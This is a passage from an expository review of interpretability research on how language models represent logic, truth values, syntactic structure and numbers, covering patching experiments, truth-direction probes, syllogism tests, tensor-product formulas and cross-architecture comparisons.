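After a few worked examples, the model should write a short proof that begins "A is true". Mistral 7B wrote correct proofs for about 70% of the problems with "or", and Gemma 2 9B for about 83%. Hong and colleagues analysed the choice of the first letter, because it already requires finding the rule and the relevant fact. If the question asks about E instead of C, the first letter should be D instead of A. Patching between the two versions revealed four groups of attention heads in Gemma 2 9B:

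1. At the C in the question, rule-locating heads find the rule that concludes C. One such head puts over 85% of its attention on the C in "A or B implies C".
2. Mover heads carry this information to the end of the prompt.
3. Fact-processing heads use it to find the relevant fact. One of them gives about 60% of its attention within the problem to "A is true".
4. Decision heads focus on the letter A itself, which becomes the first letter of the proof.

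Hong and colleagues let the 13 heads in these four groups run normally and fixed every other head to its activity on the question about E. The right letter kept about 94% of its usual lead over D. When they also fixed any one of the four groups, most or all of that lead disappeared. In another test, they swapped the order of the two rules in the prompt, which leaves the answer unchanged. They then took the vectors that the rule-locating heads match against in the reordered prompt and patched them into the original. This disrupted the answer, as one would expect if these heads look up a rule's position.

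The feed-forward layers contributed little, whereas in arithmetic they perform most of the addition. This may be because the answer is already in the prompt. To find A, a model can look up the rule for C and then pick the letter given as true. This works on problems with "or" even if the model has no general representation of "or", and Hong and colleagues tested the two smaller models only on such problems.

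The results for Gemma 2 27B come closer to evidence that a model represents connectives. It wrote correct proofs for 86% of problems with either connective. If the rule is "A and B implies C", the relevant fact is that B is false, so the proof should start with B. Some heads in this model attend to the words "and" and "or", and patching these heads between versions of the prompt with different connectives strongly affected the answer.

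A circuit with clearly separate steps isn't necessarily more reliable. Hong and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers on the task, and these were almost always right even though they mixed the steps together. They also began working out answers earlier than the larger models, which did little of the work until they reached the question.

### Truth and the word "not"

Other researchers have looked for a "truth direction", a direction in the internal state along which true statements score higher than false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They ran Llama 2 13B on this statement and replaced some of its internal states with those from a version about Toronto. One group of states that affected whether the model labelled the statement true or false was at the end of the statement, which suggests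 that these states summarise whether it is true. Their direction was the average state for true statements minus the average for false ones. Shifting states along such directions could make a model treat false statements as true, and vice versa.

If this direction represents truth, it should also separate true from false negated statements. In early layers of Llama 2 13B, however, the direction from false to true statements about cities pointed the opposite way when the statements contained "not". In layer 12 the two directions were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model may also represent close association. Paris and France are closely associated even in the false statement "Paris is not in France".

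Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the pattern with two directions. They approximate the state for a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P reverses under negation. If, for simplicity, the two are perpendicular and of equal length, four statements about Bhopal, a city in India, have these coordinates:

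| Statement | True? | Along t_G | Along t_P | Probe trained on affirmatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bhopal is in Peru | no | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bhopal is not in India | no | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bhopal is not in Peru | yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly t_G + t_P, so how well it separates true from false negated statements depends on |t_G|² − |t_P|². It works on negated statements if t_G is longer, fails if the lengths are equal, and labels true statements false and false ones true if t_P is longer. The shift that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers is what one would expect if t_G grows relative to t_P.

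The coordinate along t_P gives the truth value the statement would have without "not", while the coordinate along t_G gives the truth value of the whole statement. If t_P represents truth and not just association, the state contains both the input and the output of negation. Bürger and colleagues left interventions on these directions to future work, so their results don't show that the model computes one truth value from the other.

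In Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a random true statement had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a random false one. Guessing would give 0.5. The paper's classifier, trained on both affirmative and negated statements, correctly labeled 93.9% of statements on new topics.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes in eight Llama models on affirmative statements only, then tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and most of the other models fell in between. The researchers infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass.

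### "And" and "or"

Bürger and colleagues found that the direction t_G also separated true from false statements joined by "and" or "or", although they had not used such statements to find it. They found no third major direction when they added these statements to the analysis. Bao and colleagues had similar success with Llama 3.1 8B, though the results for "or" were weaker on three topics.

True and false statements can be well separated even if the model doesn't represent the connectives, because counting the true parts would be enough. True "and" statements have two true parts and false ones have at most one, while true "or" statements have at least one and false ones have none. A direction that recorded only this count would have an AUROC of 1 on each set. A test of whether the model represents the connectives has to compare statements with exactly one true part, which should fall on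 the "false" side with "and" and on the "true" side with "or". A classifier with a fixed cutoff comes closer to this test, and by that measure Bürger and colleagues' method did better on both connectives than two earlier methods. But the two sets also differ in their wording ("both … and", "either … or"), which could shift the scores.

### What a truth direction may track

A truth direction can arise without any logical inference. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to occur with other true ones, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true from false, because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict what came next.

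*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for correct answers have nearly perpendicular directions on different tasks, and that training on a mixture of tasks doesn't solve the problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and later layers for reasoning tasks. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed these directions. A direction that handles "not" correctly in statements about cities may therefore not work for the conclusion of an argument.

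Even a perfect truth direction, one that separated every true statement from every false one, wouldn't identify valid arguments. "All pilots are blond" is false, but it follows from "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond." To check the inference, a researcher would need to find a representation in the network of how the conclusion relates to the premises.

### Why the evidence is thinner than for arithmetic

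Numbers allow much more specific predictions than truth values do. When Levy and Geva moved a digit to the opposite point on its circle, only one of many possible answers matched their prediction. An intervention on truth can only turn "true" into "false" or back, and many kinds of damage could do the same. A number probe can also be tested on hundreds of numbers that were not in its training data, while a truth probe has only two possible labels.

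The circuits for logic were also found using only a few fixed templates. None of the experiments described here copied a state for "some" into an argument with "all" and checked whether the model then rejected the conclusions that no longer followed. Such a test would correspond to the arithmetic experiment in which copying the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February". Feucht and colleagues also traced that sum to individual neurons and their outputs, whereas Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly analysed where attention heads attend, not the content of the vectors.

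### Which logic the answers follow

The right answer in logic can depend on convention. In traditional Aristotelian logic, "Some unicorns are hairy animals" follows from "All unicorns are hairy animals", on the assumption that the terms in a universal statement apply to something. Logicians call this assumption existential import. In modern logic the inference is invalid, because the premise can be true when there are no unicorns. With existential import, 24 forms of syllogism are valid, and without it only 15 are.

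Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, asked models about all 24 forms in English and Chinese. Half of the syllogisms had a subject class with members, and half had an empty one. They scored each model by both standards. The shares of English arguments that each model accepted follow from those scores by arithmetic:

| Model | 15 forms valid in both logics | 9 other forms, class has members | 9 other forms, class is empty |
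|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 3% | 96% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100% | 20% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93% | 71% | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 100% | 6% | 7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5 followed modern logic perfectly. The thinking version of Qwen3 8B, which reasons in writing before it answers, followed it much more closely than the ordinary version did. Asking ordinary models to think step by step produced a smaller shift toward modern logic.

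Zang and colleagues describe a shift from traditional to modern logic as models become more capable. It is doubtful that the less capable models follow traditional logic, because every form in the test is valid in traditional logic. A model that called every argument valid would score 100% by the traditional standard and 62.5% by the modern one, which are exactly Qwen3 0.6B's English scores. Without arguments that are invalid in traditional logic, the test can't distinguish a model that applies traditional logic from one that calls everything valid.

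Gemini's answers fit neither logic. It accepted almost all of the nine disputed forms when the subject class was empty and almost none when it had members, although the premises guarantee the conclusion only when the class has members. Perhaps a premise about an empty class, such as unicorns, leads the model to suppose that the class has members. Whatever the reason, its answers for the same form changed with the content.

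Small models' performance can also depend heavily on notation. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained Flan-T5 models to judge whether conclusions followed, with the same problems written in English or in several formal languages. On one set, the larger model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.69 in English but only 0.28 in standard logical notation. There were only 144 training problems and 61 test problems, so the gap may reflect how quickly the model learned a notation more than how it reasons.

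In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) test whether models have learned a procedure by checking whether a model that can handle a long argument can also handle its parts. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base and GPT-4o-mini to pick out the premises needed for a conclusion, using invented words so that prior beliefs would not affect the answers. Models trained on simple inferences handled longer ones to some extent, but models trained only on complex inferences did much worse on the simpler ones contained in them. Such a model might infer "all a are d" from "all a are b, all b are c, all c are d", yet fail to infer "all a are c" from the first two premises.

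## Replacing internal states with a symbolic formula

"All A are B" doesn't mean the same as "All B are A", and 4 − 7 doesn't equal 7 − 4. To work with either, a network has to represent both the elements and their positions. Most of the probes and interventions described so far targeted one quantity at a time, such as a digit or a truth value. Another approach is to write a formula for the whole internal state, including each element's position, and test whether the network still works when the formula's output replaces that state.

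### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents an expression by adding up one vector for each element. If the vector for 4 is (1, 2) and the vector for 7 is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) in either order. The minus sign adds the same vector in both cases, so 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 have the same representation, although one equals −3 and the other equals 3. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network ties each element to its place.

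In a transformer, "4" and "7" each start in their own residual stream, so nothing needs to be tied together at first. That becomes necessary when one vector has to hold several elements, as the stream at "=" does after attention has copied both operands there.

One solution is to use an unrelated vector for every combination, such as "4 in first place" and "4 in second place". This is practical for a few digits, but language would require a separate vector for every word in every grammatical position. Whatever the network learned about a word as a subject would also be no help when the same word appeared as an object.

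### Fillers and roles

Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, build the code for each combination out of two reusable parts. The elements are called fillers and their places are called roles. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r, and the code for the whole structure is

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role and arranges the products in a table. The formula then adds up the tables for all the role-filler pairs. W is a matrix that turns the summed table into a vector of the right length, and b is a constant vector.

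For the two subtractions, let the role "first number" be (1, 0) and the role "second number" be (1, 1). Each table has two rows:

| Expression | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 − 7 | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (4, 3), (3, 1) |
| 7 − 4 | (3, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (4, 1), (3, 2) |

If W lists the four entries in order and b is zero, the codes are (4, 3, 3, 1) for 4 − 7 and (4, 1, 3, 2) for 7 − 4, so they now preserve the order. Subtracting the second entry of each row from the first recovers the vector for the first number. For 4 − 7 this gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), the vector for 4, and for 7 − 4 it gives (3, 1), the vector for 7. Such recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

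Recovering a filler takes only weighted sums, which are all a linear probe computes. Zhang and McCoy used this to build probes directly from fitted formulas, without training them to classify anything. These probes performed about as well as ordinary trained ones. If the formula is right, it would explain why linear probes work so often.

### Fitting the formula and swapping it in

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test whether ordinary networks arrive at such codes without anyone designing them to. Their method, DISCOVER, has four steps:

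1. Choose the fillers and a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to every element of an input.
2. Run the network on many inputs and save its internal states.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the saved states.
4. On new inputs, put the formula's output in place of the real states, let the rest of the network run, and count how often it still gives the right answer.

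Step 3 fits the formula only to approximate the internal states, so step 4 tests it on something it wasn't trained to do. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, trains its rotation to make interventions succeed.

McCoy and colleagues first tried this on small networks that copied lists of up to six letters, reversed them, or interleaved them by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. They used feed-forward networks, recurrent networks (which read one letter at a time and update a single state) and transformers. They also built a transformer whose output half received only the vector at the first letter, so that vector had to hold the entire list.

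The formula worked best when a letter's role gave its place counted from both ends. With these roles, average accuracy after the swap was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the remaining one. A formula that gave every letter the same role did poorly, as it should, because it loses the order. It did much better on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, for which the order of the input doesn't matter. So the formula doesn't seem to find order in a network regardless of whether the task needs it. (The next section covers other evidence on whether representations depend on the architecture.)

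In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, a separate group (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) found a similar structure in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They treated the 64 squares as roles and the three possible contents of a square (empty, own piece, opponent's piece) as fillers. Their probe identified the squares' contents with 99% accuracy. Ordinary linear probes had done the same with 192 separate directions, but the new probe needed only 58% as many parameters, and most of the separate directions could be computed from it. Editing the model's internal state along the probe's directions to change a square's contents also changed the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require. Edits along the separate directions worked about as well, however, so this result doesn't favour the role-filler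 account.

### GPT-OSS on arithmetic, logic, code and language

The largest test was on GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model that OpenAI released in 2025. McCoy and colleagues gave it six tasks:

- arithmetic of the form a * b + c or a + b * c, with whole numbers from −9 to 9
- syllogisms, where the model had to return the first of four listed conclusions that followed from two premises
- short Python programs on lists of letters, where it had to predict the output
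- three ways of rewriting an English sentence: in the passive, in the present tense, or as a question

They replaced the model's states at every layer, for every token from the start of the problem up to the start of the model's reply. Only the fixed instructions and worked examples before the problem kept their real states.

In the role scheme that worked best, the state at each token contains that token and all the earlier ones. Each earlier token's role combines its own position with that of the token whose state holds it. In "The spy helped the poet", for instance, the state at "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as held by the verb". Positions were defined separately for each task. In arithmetic, they recorded whether a token was a digit, a minus sign or an operator, which number it belonged to, whether that number was negative, and which operators had already appeared.

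With this scheme, accuracy after the swap was very close to the model's normal accuracy on all six tasks. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. A scheme based only on word order did nearly as well on the three language tasks. Schemes in which each state held only its own token did worse than the best scheme on all six tasks.

### Editing one part of the structure

Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can change one element by subtracting its role-filler pair from the model's real state and adding another. For example, the correct answer to −2 + 3 * −4 is −14. McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's vectors for the 3 and added those for an 8 in the same role, at every token that should contain the number. GPT-OSS then answered −34, the value of −2 + 8 * −4. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 types of edit across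 the six tasks was 90.3%.

An edit that changes a filler is the less demanding kind. It worked almost as well when McCoy and colleagues altered only the state at the edited token, so much of its effect may come from making the state at "3" resemble the state at "8". That would change the answer under almost any account of how the model calculates.

Edits to roles are harder to explain without some representation of structure. McCoy and colleagues swapped the positions of two numbers in an expression, again with 97.8% success, and moved a letter from one Python list to another with 95% success. They also moved adjectives, so that the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if it were about polite economists. These edits worked much less well when confined to the tokens being moved, which suggests that structural information is spread over many tokens.

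Moving an adjective seems to involve more than changing its place in the word order. McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both moved "popular" from fifth to eighth place. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", the adjective moves from a phrase that describes the subject to the object of the sentence. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", it moves from the object to a phrase that describes the object. If only word order mattered, either edit should work on either sentence. In pairs like this one, with prepositional phrases, the edit made for the other sentence worked at most 7% of the time, compared with at least 94% for the right one. With relative clauses ("who stops the professor"), the wrong edit worked in up to 61% of cases, so word order seems to play some part there.

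### Pairs left out of the fitting

The formula can fit a network's codes well even if the network doesn't build them out of separate fillers and roles. It is flexible enough to fit an unrelated vector for every filler-role pair, which is the wasteful solution it was supposed to improve on. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with networks whose codes they had constructed, using true tensor products in some and a random vector for each pair in others. The formula reproduced both kinds of code well on ordinary test examples. When some pairs were left out of the fitting, it still predicted their codes in the tensor-product networks but failed completely in the random-vector ones.

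They then ran the same test on the trained networks. In the letter tasks, for example, they never included a C in third place in the fitting, although the network had seen many of them. The baseline was a formula that places all the familiar letters correctly and guesses the order of the rest. With n unfamiliar pairs of letter and position, it would be right 1/n! of the time, or half the time when there are two.

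The letter networks scored well above this baseline when several pairs were new, except for the standard transformer trained to interleave. In GPT-OSS, accuracy on problems with two new pairs was 94% for syllogisms and 100% for code and all three language tasks, but only 43% for arithmetic. Those figures come from the examples used to tune the method. On separate test examples, arithmetic was again the only task on which the formula didn't clearly beat the baseline.

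For arithmetic, 43% is even worse than it looks, because swapping the two factors of a product doesn't change the answer, so guessing which number goes where should succeed more than half the time. McCoy and colleagues say that noise could explain cases like this. The test was also hard, because it left out three of the ten digits from each place in the expression, so the formula had fewer digits from which to learn each role. But ten digits, three places and two signs make only about 60 combinations, and a model could easily have a separate code for each. The arithmetic results are therefore compatible with a lookup table of numbers and their places, even though the edits worked.

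### How far the formula reaches

People supplied all the role schemes, although earlier work included a version of the method that learns the roles itself. The best scheme for GPT-OSS was different for each task. This raises the worry that a sufficiently elaborate scheme will fit anything. McCoy and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose familiar tasks to study how a model encodes structure, not which structure it encodes. They also point out that once the roles are fixed, the formula can produce only a narrow class of codes. For example, counting places from the left is a sensible scheme, but it failed on recurrent networks that reversed lists.

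The better schemes may also do better because they have more roles, and so more numbers to adjust, but McCoy and colleagues show that several large schemes did worse than smaller ones. In the letter tasks, a scheme that identified each letter by its two neighbours had 729 roles and always did worse than counting from both ends, which has 21. On syllogisms, the task-specific scheme, with 1,772 roles, did better than the word-order scheme, with 1,956. This is good evidence that the number of roles isn't the main factor overall, but it doesn't rule out that explanation for arithmetic, where the best scheme had 185 roles and the next best had 94.

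The formula's output can also contain more information than the state it replaces. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the states of seven language models at the full stop after a sentence, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that state. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, this network perfectly reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the real states and 96% from the formula's output. They take this as a sign that the model's code is a noisy version of an exact symbolic one, since the network was trained only on real states and must have learned the structure from them. That is plausible, but the formula also receives the words and their positions as input, so it can restore details that the real state had lost. A successful swap therefore shows that the model can use a code of this form, but not that the original state contained every part of it.

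A particular tool may also miss structure that is present in the full state. Some researchers have proposed monitoring models through a small part of the residual stream that translates easily into words. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested three open models in *A Bag of Concepts?* and found that a probe could identify who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full stream, but did worse on that small part than on a random part of the same size.

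McCoy and colleagues say they describe the form of the representations, not how the network produces them. The formula also leaves out how the model gets from the problem to the answer. It adds one contribution per element, and each contribution depends only on that element and its role, so there is no term for the product of 3 and −4. GPT-OSS still answers correctly when the formula's output replaces its internal states, so it must be able to do the multiplication afterwards, in the states of the tokens it generates. The original states may already hold the product, but the model doesn't need it there to answer correctly. In the formula, 3 and 8 are unrelated labels, which leaves open whether their vectors lie on a helix or on circles, as the experiments on addition suggest for other models.

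The method is of limited use for judging a model's reasoning. GPT-OSS solved only 76% of the syllogisms with its own states, so an accurate formula for how it encodes the premises describes a model that often draws the wrong conclusion. Some of the errors may be a matter of convention, because the test assumed that every class has members, as traditional logic does. The test also scored the model after the swap on right answers rather than agreement with the original model, so a similar score doesn't establish that the model still makes the same mistakes.

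A structured code doesn't guarantee sound generalisation either. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often failed when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop systematic codes only for the combinations in its training data. The withheld-pair test can't rule this out, because it withholds pairs from the formula but not from the network. To meet the standard of procedure, a model would have to handle combinations that were absent from its own training.

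## Comparisons across architectures, training data and input types

Nearly all the language models discussed so far are transformers, so the way they store numbers might depend on that design. To find out, researchers have compared transformers with other kinds of network, changed the training text, and compared how networks represent numbers in text and in pictures. Two networks may learn the same regularities in numbers, or even space the numbers in the same way, and still calculate with them differently.

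### The same waves in every system trained on text

Fu and colleagues split the number embeddings of many systems into waves. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. In every case, the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 were much stronger than waves of similar frequency.

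The same spikes appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers such as 50 more often than 49 or 51, so the counts rise at regular intervals. Embeddings that reflected only how common each number is would therefore have the spikes too.

This makes agreement between models harder to interpret. Štefánik and colleagues ranked the waves in the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, and the same 63 waves ranked highest in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff that gave complete agreement. The models agreed less on other tokens at that cutoff, so the result isn't trivial, but some of the agreement could come from the counts.

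They also compared the spacing of number embeddings across models. For each model, they measured the similarity of every pair of these embeddings, then correlated the similarities between models. In every pair of models, the correlation was higher for numbers than for a random sample of shared tokens, although the Phi models matched the others less well.

Comparing the spacing between numbers does not capture direction, however. If one network places 1, 2 and 3 at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and another places them at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), all the distances match, but changing the first coordinate changes the number only in the first network. All eight models are transformers, so "universal" in the paper's title covers different model families but not different architectures.

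### Waves that a probe can't read

For a controlled comparison, Fu and colleagues trained networks with roughly 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing. For remainders after division by T,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

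κ, expressed as a percentage, is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. With T = 10, a κ of 85 means the probe gets about 87% of the remainders right. The table gives κ for remainders after division by 10, under two optimizers (rules for turning errors into changes to the weights).

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78 | 70 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 | 80 |
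| LSTM | no result | about 0 |

The LSTM, a recurrent network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer, but its probe did no better than guessing. Recurrence alone can't explain the probe's failure, since Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are also recurrent.

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how this can happen. If the embeddings have no power at period T or its harmonics (the waves that fit a whole number of times into T), numbers with different remainders when divided by T have the same average embedding, and a logistic regression cannot learn to tell the remainders apart. But even high power at those frequencies does not guarantee that a linear probe will succeed.

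Their construction is easy to follow with the numbers 0 to 24 and remainders after division by 5. Write each number as n = 5m + r, where r is the remainder and m says which block of five the number belongs to. Then give each number an embedding with a single entry, r + Bm, and compare a small B with a large one:

| Number | r | m | Entry with B = 0.1 | Entry with B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
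| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3.1 | 8 |
| 22 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 22 |

With B = 0.1, numbers with remainder 2 lie between 2.0 and 2.4, and those with remainder 3 lie between 3.0 and 3.4, so four cutoffs separate the five remainders perfectly. With B = 5, the entry is the number itself, so the remainders repeat along the line as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 and so on. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most five stretches and assign one remainder to each. Every run of five consecutive numbers contains each remainder once, so the classifier gets one in five right within a stretch, and each of the four cutoffs can add at most one more correct answer. The classifier can therefore get at most 5 + 4 = 9 of the 25 numbers right, or 36%.

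The power at period 5 and its harmonics is still the same in both versions. It equals the number of embeddings times the variance of the five group averages, here 25 × 2 = 50. Changing B shifts all five averages by the same amount, so their variance stays the same.

This small case doesn't quite reproduce what happened in the LSTM, because a straight line has power at every frequency and so has no spike at period 5. *Convergent Evolution* gives a larger example that does have a spike, using 1,000 numbers, remainders after division by 10, and the entry 5r + 31m. The same formula gives the wave of period 10 about 2.6 times the power of its neighbours, yet a linear classifier still does little better than guessing.

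A probe's success depends on how far apart the remainders lie compared with the spread among numbers that share a remainder. In the LSTM, that spread was large in the directions that would have separated the remainders. The LSTM's separability, as Fu and colleagues measured it, was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, partly fixed this. With them, the same LSTM reached a κ of 85 for odd and even and 39 for the last digit. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. The LSTM also had fewer weights than the transformer (232 million against 320 million), but the improvement from residual connections suggests that size wasn't the main problem.

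Fu and colleagues present their result as a warning to earlier researchers, including Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, who saw spikes in the spectrum and inferred that a network had learned remainders. This is a little unfair to both groups, who also removed waves from their networks and measured the effect. The warning applies better to studies that examine only the spectrum. A low κ doesn't rule out that later layers compute the remainder, as they may in OLMo 2 32B, which adds well despite its irregular embeddings.

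### What the text, the tokenizer and the number base contribute

The transformer's embeddings owe their readable remainders to several features of ordinary text. Fu and colleagues removed these features one at a time and measured κ for the last digit:

| Change to what the transformer sees in training | κ |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers within view of each other | 77.2 |
| At most two numbers within view of each other | 53.0 |
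| Each number isolated from all others | 45.0 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers exchanged between documents | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The spikes survived all these changes, even the last, which preserves only how often each number occurs. Readable remainders depend on more than frequency. Nearby words and numbers both help, the words perhaps because prices, dates and measurements tend to end in different digits.

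When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models on addition, the one trained on normal text learned much faster than the one trained on text with randomly redrawn numbers. They suggest that readable remainders help with arithmetic. But the random numbers would also have kept the second model from learning anything else about numbers from context, such as which are large, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of remainders.

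Probes recover remainders less reliably when the divisor is not a factor of 10. In the 300-million-weight models, probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance. Eight published models with 124 million to 671 billion weights all scored close to 100 for division by 2, 5 and 10. Llama 3 8B scored 99.8 for division by 3 but failed on 7, and only DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, did well on both 7 (84) and 9 (92).

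A network can also learn such codes from arithmetic alone, but the outcome then depends on the tokenizer. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights to add numbers of up to nine digits, with three digits per token. In 1,700 + 2,600, the last groups are 700 and 600, which add up to 1,300. The model therefore has to write 300, which is the sum modulo 1,000, and carry 1. Because 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, a code for the remainders after division by these numbers is useful for the task. The networks learned such codes with both optimizers, and the remainders could be read from them almost perfectly.

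This pressure disappeared when every operand and every sum fitted into a single token. If no sum exceeds 999, nothing wraps around, and the training examples are equally consistent with addition modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111. The embeddings then varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and probes stayed near chance. One of the two networks trained with AdamW generalised after a delay like the one in grokking, and the other never did. In a further test on six-digit sums, the code appeared with three digits per token but not with six, which confirmed the role of the tokenizer.

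The remainders that networks learned depended on the number base. Networks trained on sums in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, instead of the 2, 5 and 10 found in base 10. In base 16, probes could not detect any. Fu and colleagues argue that a network can solve smaller problems and combine them when the base splits into factors with no common divisor greater than 1, as 10 and 15 do but 16 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) does not. McCracken and colleagues describe a similar method for modular addition. The explanation is reasonable, but 16 is the only base Fu and colleagues tried that can't be split this way.

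### Networks that learn to count

All of these networks learned from written numerals. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a task without numerals. The network receives between 1 and 20 demonstration symbols, followed by a trigger symbol, and must produce the same number of response symbols and then stop. The quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 never occurred in training. Recurrent networks and transformers both learned the task almost perfectly.

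A programmer could match the number of responses to the number of demonstration symbols with one counter that goes up during the demonstration and down during the response, or with two counters that only go up and a test for whether they are equal. Distributed alignment search supported the single-counter solution in recurrent networks whose demonstration and response symbols differed. After such a network reads its third demonstration symbol, a researcher can replace the part of its state that holds the count with the same part from a sequence that has reached seven. If the trigger comes next, the network should produce seven responses.

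No single neuron represented the count. In an LSTM with a 20-entry state, two entries visibly rose and fell with the count, but exchanging those two gave the predicted behaviour only about 40% of the time. The count was also less exact than a variable in a computer program, because exchanges failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. This may be partly because the networks had more practice with small counts. People show similar effects of size and distance, which the next section covers.

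In one recurrent network, the state moved along a straight line as the count went up and back along a parallel line as it went down. This fits Fu and colleagues' results with number bases, since nothing in a task without decimal numerals would lead a network to arrange its counts in tens.

The evidence was less clear when the demonstration and the response used the same symbol. The usual search, which allows only rotations of the state, did poorly on those networks. When Grant and colleagues allowed any reversible linear transformation, the exchanges succeeded more than 95% of the time. But they succeeded about as often when the researchers assumed two counters instead of one, because subtracting one counter from the other gives the single count. Researchers who use a more flexible search can therefore control a network better, but they learn less about which procedure it uses.

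The transformers in this experiment, which had at most two layers, recomputed the count from the whole sequence at each step instead of keeping a running count. They added 1 for every demonstration symbol and subtracted 1 for every response. After three demonstration symbols and two responses, the total is 1, so one more response is due. Grant and colleagues tested this by replacing the entire state at the latest token, after the first layer, with one from a different sequence. A network that stored its count there should have continued as if it had seen the other sequence. The transformers still continued the original sequence about 96% of the time.

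Attention limited how these transformers could count. To update a running count, a token needs the count from the token before it, but attention in one layer can read only what earlier layers have written. Each step of counting therefore needs another layer, and a two-layer network can't take 20 steps. Models with dozens of layers can take more steps, and models that reason in writing can read their intermediate results back in. Some of the transformers also relied partly on a symbol's position in the sequence. When irrelevant symbols made position unreliable, the share of exchanges that matched the account based on adding and subtracting rose from 80% to 93.5%.

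The architecture therefore affected the procedure in this task. McCoy and colleagues' role-filler formula fitted feed-forward, recurrent and transformer networks, but it describes how a network's state stores a list, which is less demanding than keeping a count up to date.

### The same number from text and from a picture

A single model can also receive the same problem as text or in an image. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemma4-12B represents the answer 52 in the same way for 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, with each problem given in both forms. The model feeds text and images into the same residual stream, so researchers can check whether the answer lies along the same directions in all four cases.

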